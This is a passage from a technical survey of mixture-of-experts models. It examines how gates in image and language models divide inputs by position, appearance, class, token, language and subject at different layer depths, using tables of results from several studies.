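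Both factors could matter, in which case the share of patches that change expert would show how much each one does. Neither test isolates a single factor perfectly, because the first mixture layer is in the second block. Attention has already mixed information between patches by then, and a change to one patch also affects what its neighbours contribute.

The gates also favoured one expert more strongly in deeper layers. In the lower layers, the two selected experts had similar and usually low weights (with 32 experts, the top weight can be as low as 1/32). Towards the output, the first expert's weight approached 1 and the second's approached 0. A little random noise added to the gates' scores during training changed about 15% of the choices in earlier layers but only 2–3% in deeper ones, so many of the early choices that make up the position pattern were between experts with nearly equal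 scores.

It may also have mattered little which early expert received a patch, unless those experts produced very large outputs. V-MoE does not rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to one, so an expert selected with a weight of 0.05 adds only a twentieth of its output to the hidden state. Consistent with this, replacing a single learned gate with a random one did the most damage when the gate was near the network's output.

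### A useful division by place that ordinary training missed

In photographs, position may be useful mainly because it predicts appearance. *Spatial Mixture-of-Experts* (Dryden and Hoefler, 2022) instead uses data in which location itself determines the right computation. The gate in its layer ignores the input. It is a learned table with one score for each expert at each grid point, and the layer applies the highest-scoring experts at that point. The experts are small convolution filters, which compute weighted sums over a point and its neighbours. The design makes the experts location-based, so the open question is whether training learns the right scores.

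The main test was a simulation of heat spreading across a 64 × 64 grid. Each point belonged to one of three regions, where heat spread at a rate of 0.25, 0.025 or 0.0025, and the map of regions was the same in all 100,000 examples. The network received the current heat at every point and had to predict the next step. Three experts with nine weights each can solve this exactly if each handles one type of region.

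| Model | Points predicted to within 1% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 91.3% |
| Three filters blended with separate softmax weights at each point | 91.5% |
| Small V-MoE | 93.8% |
| Spatial mixture, ordinary training | 91.5% |
| Spatial mixture, error damping only | 91.6% |
| Spatial mixture, routing loss only | 96.7% |
| Spatial mixture, routing loss and error damping | 100.0% |

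The models that scored between 91% and 94% appear to have learned one average rate of spreading for the whole grid, so the spatial mixture, at about 91%, had learned almost nothing about location under ordinary training. Its gate rarely changed its initial choices.

Dryden and Hoefler therefore trained the gate with a separate loss. At each point, they counted the gate's choice as wrong if the error signal reaching the selected expert was among the largest 30%. Suppose the gate picks expert 1 out of three. If the choice counts as right, the gate's targets at that point are 1 for expert 1 and 0 for the others. If it counts as wrong, the targets are 0 for expert 1 and ½ for each of the others, since nobody knows which of them would have been better. A second change, error damping, cuts the corrections to an expert to a tenth of their size at wrongly assigned points, so that it doesn't adapt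 to points the gate will soon assign to other experts. With both changes, the mixture learned the correct map and the correct filters in eight passes through the data.

They attribute the original failure to the kind of error in these tasks. A signed error shows whether an expert's prediction should rise or fall, but not whether a different expert should have made it. Another, simpler reason may be that the prediction error could not correct the gate. In the default version of the layer, the gate selects experts but does not multiply their outputs by its weights, and the test of ordinary training may have used this version. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the model that blended three filters did use its weights, had the same number of parameters as the spatial mixture, and still failed.

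With six experts instead of three, the spatial mixture also scored 100%, but it learned duplicate filters, so two experts could handle different places while computing the same thing. Anyone looking only at a map of the gate's choices would have inferred more kinds of region than the data contained.

The approach also worked on weather forecasting, where each grid point always represents the same place on Earth. Dryden and Hoefler took a standard convolutional forecasting network and replaced its 3 × 3 convolutions with spatial mixtures. The error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 1.80 to 1.69 degrees, and to 1.66 when the gate started with different experts for land and sea. With a fixed random gate, the error rose to 1.89, so dividing the grid helped only when the division was suitable.

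The same replacement helped much less with photographs. It raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.83% to 81.33%, while a wider ordinary network with a comparable number of parameters reached 81.76%. This makes it less surprising that gates in photograph classifiers stop relying on position in later layers. A dog's class doesn't depend on where it appears in the picture, whereas the same temperature can lead to different weather over land and sea.

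### Colour, class and size in convolutional networks

In *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability*, Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues (2022) returned to routing whole images, as in 2013. They inserted one mixture into ResNet-18, a convolutional network, at one of four depths, and the gate selected two experts per image. The images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

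They compared two ways of keeping the experts in use. Soft constraints add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. Hard constraints, which they modelled on the 2013 rule, block an overused expert for a whole batch. The table gives results for ten experts, averaged over three runs. The network without a mixture scored 72.62%.

| Balancing method | Experts in use, earliest position | Experts in use, latest position | Accuracy, earliest position | Accuracy, latest position |
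|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft: importance loss | 10 | 10 | 71.51% | 71.61% |
| Soft: divergence loss | 10 | 10 | 71.32% | 71.99% |
| Hard: relative importance | 5.3 | 10 | 71.60% | 72.84% |
| Hard: mean importance | 2.0 | 3.7 | 72.28% | 73.09% |

The method that left most experts idle had the highest accuracy at both positions, although the differences are small. Its rule limits an expert's average share, with a margin of 0.3, whereas the 2013 rule limits an expert's accumulated lead. With four experts, the newer rule blocks an expert only when its average share exceeds about 0.55, so two experts can divide all the images between them indefinitely. Only two or three of the four usually stayed in use.

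The gate divided images by their dominant colours at the earliest position and by groups of classes at the latest position. Similar groups appeared under different balancing methods and gate designs. One expert received high weights for poppies, roses, tulips and sunflowers, and another for dolphins, sharks and whales.

The researchers describe these groups as flowers, marine animals, trees and furniture, but the full lists are more mixed. The expert for flowers also received oranges. The expert for marine animals had equal weights on mountains and dolphins, and in a network with a different gate, the same kind of group included clouds. The expert for furniture and household objects had its two highest weights on chairs and cockroaches. Dolphins and mountains often appear in blue pictures, and small photographs of chairs and cockroaches often have plain backgrounds. The late gate may therefore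 still have relied partly on colour and background, which correlate with class. Recolouring the images or placing the objects on new backgrounds would show how much the division depends on these cues.

To test the experts independently of the gate's choices, Pavlitska and colleagues sent every test image to one expert at a time and measured that expert's accuracy on each class. The correlation between an expert's accuracy on a class and the weight the gate normally gave it for that class was 0.87 with the importance loss and 0.58 under a hard constraint. The experts trained with the importance loss therefore differed in ability as well as in what the gate sent them, although each had been trained more on its own classes.

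The study was very unlikely to find location-based experts, because its gate averages each feature over all positions before scoring an image. This removes most of the information about where things are in the image.

The same researchers also added mixtures to RetinaNet, which draws boxes around objects in photographs. RetinaNet processes an image at five levels of detail, detecting small objects at the fine levels and large ones at the coarse levels. In one version, one box-drawing expert received 66% of the weight at the finest level and almost none at the two coarsest, while another received 66% at the coarsest level and none at the finest. These experts divided the work by object size, but RetinaNet had already separated the sizes and the gate chose separately at each level, so the gate only had to distinguish the levels. The 1990 experiment was similar in that its gate received a label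 for the "what" or "where" task.

The division by size did not improve accuracy. Detectors whose experts started from random parameters scored 33.4 to 33.7 on the standard measure, compared with 35.0 for the original. Starting the experts as copies of the trained original raised the score to as much as 35.1 but made the division less distinct.

### Regions of a street scene

Routing whole images is a poor fit for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel with a class such as road, building or person. *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the network's internal feature map into a grid of regions, and the gate chooses two of eight experts for each region. The paper tests six convolutional networks on street scenes filmed from cars.

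A 3 × 3 grid generally worked best. It raised the score of ENet, a small network, from 51.8 to 55.7 on the usual measure of overlap between predicted and true areas, whereas routing the whole image at once lowered it to 31.4. Larger networks gained less, and adding mixtures to several layers usually made results much worse.

Street scenes should be a good place to look for location-based experts, because the sky is nearly always at the top and the road at the bottom. The paper's conclusion mentions spatial specialisation, but the published analysis covers how often experts were used for each class and which pairs of experts the gate selected together. It doesn't break down expert use by region, although a table of nine regions and eight experts would have only 72 entries.

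The evidence on class is also mixed. With one balancing loss, expert use differed between smaller objects such as people, riders and traffic signs. With the others, a few experts handled most classes, and large areas such as road and building dominated the counts. Even an expert used mainly for "road" could be specialising in the bottom regions rather than in the class. Comparing expert use for road and pavement within the same region would help to separate the two explanations.

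Accuracy is again a poor guide to specialisation. Without a balancing loss, the gate relied mainly on one expert, yet ENet still scored 55.72, almost the same as the 55.70 it scored with balancing. Some of the improvement over the original network must therefore come from something other than a division of labour among eight experts.

### Border and centre in the last layer

In *Mixture of Experts for Image Classification*, Videau, Leite and colleagues (2024) report the strongest exception to "where, then what". They added mixtures to Vision Transformers and to ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. In the last mixture layer of a ConvNeXt model, some experts mainly received the border of the image and others the centre. The deepest mixture layer of a Vision Transformer showed no positional pattern.

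Videau and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from convolution, which processes each place together with its immediate surroundings. Such a network may detect the edge of the image especially easily. ConvNeXt's filters cover 7 × 7 points, and near the edge they extend beyond the picture, where the network fills in zeros. Border patches could carry a trace of those zeros into the last layer. Riquelme and colleagues' explanation for their early layers could also apply here, since photographs usually have the object in the middle and background around it. Testing pictures with objects near the edge would help to decide between the two explanations.

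The Vision Transformer result is compatible with V-MoE's because the two maps cover opposite ends of the network. Position can guide the early gates without visibly affecting the last one.

Both studies find that experts specialise by class more in deeper layers, but they disagree about how significant this is. In a small Vision Transformer with six mixture layers of eight experts each, the first three layers used their experts about equally for all classes, and the last three were more selective. The clearest division was between animals and objects. But most experts served classes scattered across the list, so Videau and colleagues concluded that the experts had no coherent roles and attributed the improvements in accuracy to added capacity.

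Part of this disagreement may come from the plots. Riquelme and colleagues reordered the classes separately for each layer, which can group classes that share an expert even if they are otherwise unrelated. Videau and colleagues kept ImageNet's standard order, in which similar classes are often neighbours (118 consecutive entries are breeds of dog). An expert for 30 unrelated classes would appear as a block in Riquelme and colleagues' plots and as scattered lines in Videau and colleagues' plots. The models also differed. V-MoE had four times as many experts per layer and trained on over 200 times as many images.

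Individual images also used many experts. With eight experts per layer, an average image used seven in the Vision Transformer and six in ConvNeXt. With 32 per layer, it used 15.8 in ConvNeXt. Half the time, most experts received fewer than 20 of an image's 196 patches, and those patches were not always adjacent. An expert therefore often received small, scattered pieces that did not match an object or part of one.

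Videau and colleagues also tested how many gates to use and where to put them. The small Vision Transformer scored 79.9% without mixtures, 80.5% with mixtures in two late layers and 80.7% with mixtures in every second block. A small ConvNeXt did best with mixtures in two late layers, but this only matched the 82.1% it scored without mixtures. Going from eight experts to 16 lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy from 82.1% to 81.7% when it was trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but raised it slightly, from 83.5% to 83.6%, when it was trained on a larger version with about 14 million. The larger dataset did not make the experts' roles clearer, and their links to class became more diffuse as the number of experts grew.

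### Class groups without a learned gate

Gates may have little to do with why class appears late. In *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) started with Vision Transformers trained without a mixture of experts. They recorded the activity inside each feed-forward block, clustered patches with similar activity, and made an expert from the neurons that varied most within each cluster. Each new patch went to the expert whose average input it most resembled.

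In a model with 12 layers, the algorithm found no distinct groups in the first six. In the seventh, the model used the extracted experts in fairly similar proportions for pictures of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs. In the twelfth, it clearly used certain experts more than others for each class. The network had developed this structure without a gate, a load-balancing loss or any competition between experts. A gate added to such a network could pick up class in the later layers simply because that is where the hidden states begin to separate by class.

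The absence of early groups may also help explain V-MoE's position patterns. A load-balancing loss requires a gate to spread patches over all its experts, even when the patches form no natural groups. Position is then a convenient way to divide them, since every patch has one and all positions occur equally often. This is only a conjecture, because Berisha and colleagues studied different models and did not map their experts by position.

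The training objective probably also matters. Almost all the networks described here learned from class labels, so the later layers had to separate classes whether or not they contained experts. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* examines experts trained without class labels, which could divide the work quite differently. For example, a network that has to reproduce a picture of a chair must encode which way the chair faces, while a classifier doesn't have to. If the experts in such a network divided chairs by orientation, a study that measured only location and class would miss it.

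### What each design made easy to find

The studies differ in so many ways that their results are hard to combine into a single rule about depth.

| Study | What the gate routes | Depth of the gates | Access to position | Reported division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen and colleagues | Whole image | Both layers of two | Visible in the pixels | Position, then class |
| Riquelme and colleagues | Patch | Every second block | Added to each patch | Position or appearance early, class late |
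| Dryden and Hoefler | Grid point | One or many layers | The gate's only information | Position, by design |
| Pavlitska and colleagues, small photographs | Whole image | One of four depths | Mostly averaged away | Colour early, groups of classes late |
| Pavlitska and colleagues, object detection | One level of detail | Final subnetworks | Mostly averaged away | Object size |
| Pavlitska and colleagues, street scenes | One region of a grid | Usually one late layer | Mostly averaged away within each region | Some by class, none mapped by region |
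| Videau and colleagues, ConvNeXt | Point in the feature map | Usually two late layers | Possibly through edge effects | Border and centre in the last layer |
| Videau and colleagues, Vision Transformer | Patch | Every second block | Added to each patch | Loose groups of classes late |
| *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* | Whole image | Final classifier only | One summary vector per image | One or two classes for most experts |

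Whether a gate routes whole images or patches affects how clear a class division can look. A gate that routes whole images gives each image one set of weights, so a table by class directly records its decisions. A gate that routes patches makes hundreds of decisions per image, many of them about background, and averaging them can hide a consistent rule. The neat results in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* are therefore partly due to its design, in which the gate chose among eight experts using a summary of the whole image from a network trained to recognise ten classes.

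The depth of the mixtures creates a different bias. Engineers often put mixtures only in the last layers because early ones add computation and little accuracy. Many networks therefore have no early gates in which a division by position could appear. A survey of such models would find mostly class-based experts even if early gates tended to divide inputs by position wherever they existed.

The evidence that late layers divide inputs by class is fairly broad. It comes from both Vision Transformers and convolutional networks, and includes one method that doesn't use a learned gate. The evidence that early layers divide inputs by position rests mainly on the 2013 network and V-MoE, and only the 2013 experiment separated position from image content. A better test would train one Vision Transformer with gates at every depth and change one factor at a time, by removing the position vectors, shifting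 the training images at random, or replacing the class labels with a task of reproducing the image. If early gates still divided patches by position after the first two changes, they would have to be getting position from the image itself, as the 2013 gate did.

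## Words, languages and subjects across the layers of language models

A gate in a language model could divide text by factors such as the token's identity, grammatical role, language, subject and position in the sequence. Token identity should matter most in the first layers, where attention has added little to the token's vector. Grammar and subject depend on the surrounding words, so a gate can detect them better once attention has gathered some context. Language could matter in both the first and last layers, because the input tokens usually reveal it and the model has to choose a next token in the same language. The role of position is harder to predict because models encode it in different ways.

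*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) points out that a gate's choices almost inevitably show some correlation with these factors, because its input hidden states carry information about language, syntax and meaning. It is more informative to know how strong each correlation is at each depth, and whether it remains when the other factors are held constant.

### Four early reports

*ST-MoE* (2022) looked for roles by hand, using lists of the tokens that each expert received in a model with 32 experts per gated layer. The model had an encoder, which read text with some passages blanked out, and a decoder, which produced the missing passages. The paper found encoder experts for punctuation, verbs, proper names, numbers, and articles and conjunctions. In every encoder layer, at least one expert mainly handled the markers that stood for the blanks. But the paper picked these examples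 from among many experts with no clear role, so they do not show that experts with clear roles were typical.

The researchers found no meaningful roles for the decoder experts. For the blank markers, the entropy of the gate's choices fell from 2.2 in the encoder's first gated layer (equivalent to an even spread over about nine experts) to 1.2 in its sixth (about three experts). In every decoder layer it was 3.4, equivalent to an even spread over about 30 of the 32 experts. The researchers suspect that the decoder balanced its load over groups of tokens that were too small and too uniform.

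They gave a similar explanation for why the experts in a multilingual version specialised by type of word but not by language. One expert received both the English "for" and the French "pour". Load balancing worked within groups of two to four sequences, each usually in one language, so it discouraged specialisation by language, much as micro-batch balancing discourages specialisation by subject.

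*OpenMoE* (2024) compared several factors in a single model, also with 32 experts per gated layer. The model spread text from books, code and other sources almost evenly over the experts, and did the same with four programming languages. Natural languages differed more. Simplified and traditional Chinese, for example, went more often to experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean went more often to expert 14. The strongest pattern was by token. The ending "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it belonged to, and "have", "has" and "had" shared an expert. The paper called this context-independent specialisation.

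This also explained an apparent specialisation by subject. Expert 21 received more than its share of code and mathematics, but the tokens routed to it most often included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. A tally by subject alone would have made it look like a specialist in technical material.

The pattern formed early in training. The routes of "ed" and "an" hardly changed between saved versions of the model, even after the researchers cut the proportion of code in the training data from 52% to 20% and changed the training task. They saved a version only every 200 billion tokens, so they could not see the routes form. They saw no large differences between layers, so most of their charts show only the third gated layer. Their report therefore provides little evidence about how routes vary with depth.

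In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens that each of the eight experts received in Mixtral's first, middle and last layers, using parts of the Pile, a collection of text from different sources. The proportions were very similar for physics and computer science papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, although the researchers had expected that some experts might specialise in subjects. Only a set of artificially generated mathematics problems differed slightly. The gate routed tokens more consistently by form than by subject. It often sent all the pieces of the word "Question" to one expert, and it always sent the indentation in code to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers.

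Later that year, *OLMoE* (2024) reported much clearer sorting in a model with 64 experts per layer, of which the gate selects eight. If routing were even, each expert would receive 12.5% of any subject's tokens. In the first layer, one expert received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers, while general web text was spread much more evenly. The paper also applied this measure to Mixtral, where even routing would give 25%, and found almost every expert close to that figure.

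They also measured how consistently the gate sent each token to one expert. This vocabulary specialisation was stronger in later layers, where the choice depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the token it had just read. In layer 7, one expert received family words such as "brother" and "daughter", another received religious words, and another received place names. The family expert was also among the most heavily used on books, and an expert for units of measurement was used heavily on scientific papers and code. They conclude that subject and vocabulary are closely linked, the same problem *OpenMoE* had found with expert 21.

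| Report | Experts per gated layer | Origin of the model | Method | Clearest division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ST-MoE* | 32 | Trained from scratch | Reading lists of tokens | Type of word, in the encoder only |
| *OpenMoE* | 32 | Trained from scratch | Counting tokens, mostly in one layer | Token identity |
| Jiang and colleagues | 8 | Probably built from an ordinary model | Counting tokens in three layers | Particular words and indentation |
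| *OLMoE* | 64 | Trained from scratch | Counting tokens by source and by vocabulary | Vocabulary and specialised sources |

The researchers used the same measure for OLMoE and Mixtral, so the measure cannot explain the difference between them. They suggest that the difference comes from training. Mixtral probably started from copies of an ordinary model, Mistral 7B, so its experts would have been nearly identical at first. *OpenMoE* offers the same explanation for the weaker token pattern in Mixtral. But OLMoE also has eight times as many experts per layer as Mixtral, and nobody has tested the two possible causes separately.

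Training from scratch doesn't guarantee sorting by source either. Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on a newer model, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. This ratio is 1 if the gate ignores the source. The results were evidence against a match between experts and sources. They are compatible with OLMoE's arXiv expert, because a layer can contain a few extreme ratios while most stay close to 1. Lasy and colleagues add that the actual divisions may cut across the Pile's categories or follow syntax.

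### Languages separate, merge and separate again

The early reports disagree about whether gates sort by language. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, found that the answer depends on the layer. They used FLORES, a collection of sentences that translators have rendered into many languages, so the content stayed the same while the language changed. They compared English with 12 other languages in four models:

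| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Selected per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 |

Translations do not match token by token, so the researchers averaged the gate's weights over each whole sentence. They then computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, between the English average q and the average r for the translation. The gates' choices also become more decisive with depth, which would raise the divergence by itself. To correct for this, they divided by the gap between the maximum possible entropy and the average entropy H of the two distributions:

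D = JS(q, r) / (ln N − ½[H(q) + H(r)])

where N is the number of experts in the layer.

The corrected divergence was high in the early layers, low in the middle layers and high again in the late layers. The middle layers used similar experts for a sentence whatever its language, while the early and late layers used experts that differed more by language. This fits the idea that early layers turn words into a representation largely shared across languages, and late layers turn that representation back into words.

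The U-shaped pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In Phi-3.5-MoE it appeared only when the first two layers were left out, because the first layer used the same few experts for every language. The researchers could not explain this. OLMoE, trained mainly on English, showed the pattern only for French and Chinese, which it handles fairly well. Divergence stayed high throughout every model for Bambara, a West African language that none of them can handle.

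The models also tended to understand a language less well the more it diverged from English in the middle layers. Divergence correlated with scores on a reading test about the same passages at between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, and between −0.40 and −0.60 in GPT-OSS. Related languages use similar experts, but this explained only a small part of the pattern.

To test whether the shared experts matter, Bandarkar and colleagues identified middle-layer experts that the gate selected much more often for English mathematics than for general English. They then raised those experts' gate scores while each model solved mathematics problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS. English accuracy fell slightly in all three, so the change did not make the models better at mathematics in general.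 The researchers tuned the method for each model, and extending it slightly beyond the middle layers made results worse.

The early part of the U may reflect differences in tokens more than differences in language. A French sentence and its English translation consist mostly of different tokens, so a gate that routed by token identity alone would also separate them. The late part is similarly ambiguous, because the next French token usually differs from the next English one. But in the last layers, the gates sent different tokens of the same non-English sentence to the same experts far more consistently than they did for English. Routing by individual tokens alone would not obviously produce this pattern, so the late layers probably contain experts for producing text in languages other than English.

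### The same word with another meaning

If gates followed only token identity, a word would go to the same experts in every sentence. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* with about 1,000 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair share a word, used in either the same sense or different senses. For instance, "carry" has different senses when a person carries camping gear and when sound carries over water. The researchers asked six models to define the word in its context and recorded which experts each gate selected.

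Since the models select different numbers of experts, the researchers corrected the overlap for chance. If a gate selects k of N experts for each sentence, two random selections share k²/N experts on average. If they actually share o experts, the score is

(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical selections. In DeepSeek-R1, the gate selects 8 of 256 experts, so chance gives an overlap of 0.25, and sharing six experts gives a score of 0.74. In Mixtral, it selects two of eight, so sharing one gives only 0.33.

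In every model, the overlap was higher when the word kept its meaning, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. But averaged over layers, the difference was only a few hundredths. In DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.05 would mean about 0.4 more shared experts out of eight. Meaning evidently influences the gate, but much less than token identity does.

Sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to be similar in other ways, so the gate could have been responding to their topics. A second experiment addresses this by changing only one word in a sentence. In "My last show was glorious!", it replaces "glorious" with either "splendid", a close match, or "notable", a worse one. The close match shared more experts with the original in all six models. Together, the experiments are fairly strong evidence that gates respond to meaning as well as form.

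The difference was largest in the middle layers, where languages also converge. It generally grew with model size, although Llama-4 Scout, one of the smaller models, also showed a strong effect. Single examples can show a much larger difference. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that 86% of the experts for "bank" changed between a river and a financial context, though this is only one word in one model.

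Grammar does not seem to belong to a single depth. *ST-MoE* found experts for verbs and for articles at several depths. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) studies a model with 559 million parameters and describes spelling patterns in the first layer, themes and grammatical categories such as possessives in the second, and distinctions of tense and abstract meaning in the fourth. But most of the evidence consists of lists of tokens, and a list of verbs cannot show whether the gate routes by part of speech or by individual word. A test like the one with "carry" could settle this by using words such as "run" and "work" as both nouns and verbs.

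### Experts that serve every subject

Bandarkar and colleagues also compared general English text with English texts on mathematics and medicine. The divergence was highest in the middle layers. This pattern was the reverse of the one for languages, and weaker. It fits Herbst and colleagues' finding that OLMoE's gates sort tokens in the early layers and then more intensively in the middle ones. However, the mathematics and medical texts were instructions and answers, while the general text was ordinary sentences, so some of the divergence may reflect format.

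*The Illusion of Specialization* presents the strongest case against the idea that experts specialise in subjects. It sorts the 57 subjects of the multiple-choice test MMLU into nine areas, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each area, it averages the gate's weights and uses them to rank the experts in every layer. An expert becomes a candidate for the "standing committee" if it ranks among the top k in more than 80% of the areas (at least eight of the nine), where k is the number of experts the gate normally selects. The committee consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank.

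| Model | Gated layers | Members per layer | Committee's share of gate weight | Layers where the share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 |

These are large shares for so few experts, since an even division among 64 experts would give each one 1.6%. The leading experts were also much the same across subjects, with an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 between lists. In OLMoE, that means sharing seven or eight of the eight leading experts. Committees formed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite even though its designers added two experts that process every token, partly to free the others to specialise. The paper's summary claims that the committee consistently receives most of the gate's weight, but its tables show this in only 15 of 90 layers.

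The measurement may also exaggerate how general these experts are. By default, the researchers read the gate only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words whatever the subject, so the researchers may have mostly compared the gate's output for the same token. A gate that chose experts by token identity would then appear to use the same experts for law and chemistry.

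The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of ordinary web text, which they grouped by language because the samples had no subject labels. Small committees appeared again, but usually with different members. In the 14 layers with published results, the committees for web text together had 28 members, and only eight of these also belonged to the same layer's committee for exam questions. Chance would produce about one, so some experts do serve both kinds of text. Most committee members, however, were general only across exam subjects or only across languages.

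Load balancing suggests the same conclusion. OLMoE's experts share general web text fairly evenly, yet one expert in its first layer received 21.5% of the weight on the exam questions. If that expert's overall share is near average, it must receive unusually little weight on other text. It would then be a generalist across subjects but a specialist in something else, such as a type of token or the end of a question.

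Suppressing the committee in any one of the three layers that the researchers highlight cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's proportion of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The model left more than a third of the questions unanswered, compared with 3% before. But the researchers did not systematically compare this with suppressing random experts or equally busy ones. The result therefore shows that the model needed those experts for exam questions, but not that they were important because they were general.

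### The experts outside the committee

Even when many experts are shared across subjects, the others can still differ by subject, and the committee study contains some evidence of this. For three layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it lists the experts that ranked in the top six for at least one of nine subject areas. In layer 3, the same six experts ranked in the top six in all nine areas. In layer 11, nine experts made the list, but only the three committee members ranked in the top six in every area. The others did so in seven, six, five, three, three and one. Layer 19 was more uniform again, with five of its seven listed experts in the top six in every area. Three layers are a small sample, but they agree with Bandarkar and colleagues' finding that subjects differ most in the middle layers.

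Bandarkar and colleagues also looked for individual experts that specialised in a subject or language. They compared how often the gate selected each expert for that subject or language with how often it selected the same expert for general English. Most differences were close to zero, but a few were large. In all four models, no expert whose selection rate rose by at least 30 percentage points for mathematics or medicine showed such a rise for a language other than English.

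The complete separation is less surprising than it sounds because the groups are small. In GPT-OSS, nine of 768 experts met this standard for mathematics and 63 met it for languages other than English. Two random groups of these sizes would share no experts about 46% of the time. The same result in all four models, together with the opposite patterns by depth, is better evidence that different experts handle language and subject.

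Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked two models factual questions in many languages and compared the gates' weights in the languages where the model answered correctly with those in the languages where it failed. They excluded the first and last layers. They also excluded generalists, which they identified as experts that ranked in the top 1% by weight for more than 5% of a dataset's questions; these made up about 5% of all experts. They then switched off the experts that a statistical test linked to a particular question, typically about 20 out of 6,000. In over 40% of cases, the model could no longer answer that question.

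This is strong evidence that some experts outside the common group matter for particular facts, though an expert that matters for one fact may not matter for a whole subject. The method also works only for questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. The researchers expect such knowledge to be unusually fragile, so better-known facts may depend less on any small group of experts.

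An expert that serves several subjects may use different neurons for each. Zhou and colleagues, who found neurons for particular domains inside shared experts, tested whether routing alone could explain them. If the domains differed only in the gate's choices, every domain would rank the neurons within a given expert in the same order. Instead, two domains that shared an expert largely relied on different neurons in it. Separate sets of documents from the same domain shared 51–76% of their selected neurons, well above the overlap between domains. Counting the gate's choices would not reveal these differences within an expert.

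### Place in the sequence

The evidence on position is thinner. *OpenMoE*'s charts show some preference for particular experts at particular positions, and similar preferences at neighbouring positions. *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* (Bershatsky, 2025) argues from preliminary experiments that gates use position as well as meaning. *What Gets Activated* (2026) divides texts into five equal parts and counts the tokens that go to "driver" experts, those with a strong influence on the output. The middle of the text contributes the fewest of these tokens.

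None of these results clearly separates the effect of position from that of content. Texts often begin with titles or names and end with conclusions or questions, so a gate that sorted only by content would also produce a pattern by position. A test comparable to the random shifts in the 2013 experiment would put unrelated filler of different lengths before the same paragraph. However, attention could carry traces of the filler into the paragraph.

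A language model's gate may also have less direct access to position than an image model's gate. V-MoE adds a position vector to the hidden state. OpenMoE, like many language models, instead uses rotary position embedding, which makes attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Its gates can therefore detect a token's position only through the output of attention.

Mixtral shows an effect of closeness, which is easy to confuse with an effect of place. Jiang and colleagues measured how often consecutive tokens went to the same expert in eight kinds of text:

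| Consecutive tokens have | Expected by chance | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same first-choice expert | 12.5% | 13.6–14.9% | 23.6–28.4% | 19.7–26.3% |
| At least one expert in common | about 46% | 44.9–49.9% | 61.6–67.0% | 44.5–53.6% |

Consecutive tokens went to the same expert at close to the chance rate in the first layer and most often in the middle layers. Consecutive tokens are usually different words, so there is little reason to expect a first-layer gate that follows token identity to repeat its choice. By the middle layers, the representations of neighbouring tokens include much of the same context, which may explain why they share experts more often. The table does not show that any expert is used more at the beginning or end of a text.

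A token's position can affect whether an expert processes it, even if the gate ignores position. OpenMoE limits how many tokens each expert may handle. Once an expert is full, later tokens that the gate assigns to it skip the expert. The model dropped few tokens on text that resembled its training data, but on conversations and multilingual text it dropped a large proportion of those towards the end of the sequence. Mixtral has no such limit, but it also dropped late tokens when *OpenMoE* tested it with one. Under such a limit, a map of the positions each expert processed would show a bias towards early tokens that did not come from the gate.

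### How text differs from images

In both image and language models, the factor that best describes a gate's choices changes with depth. Early gates depend on surface features of the input. In V-MoE, they divide patches by position or appearance, and in language models they mostly follow tokens. Broader categories become more important in later layers. The gates of an image classifier can keep moving towards class until the end, because the model has to output a class. A language model, however, has to output a particular token in a particular language, and its late gates return to vocabulary and language. This order is closer to a progression from word to meaning and back to word than to the 2013 network's progression from location to class.

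Text also has no two factors as independent as position and class were in the 2013 experiment. A Thai character reveals the language, an equals sign suggests mathematics or code, and family words are more common in novels than in physics papers. Comparisons that hold one factor fixed still change another. Translated sentences keep the content but change nearly all the tokens, and pairs of sentences with "carry" keep the word but change the context.

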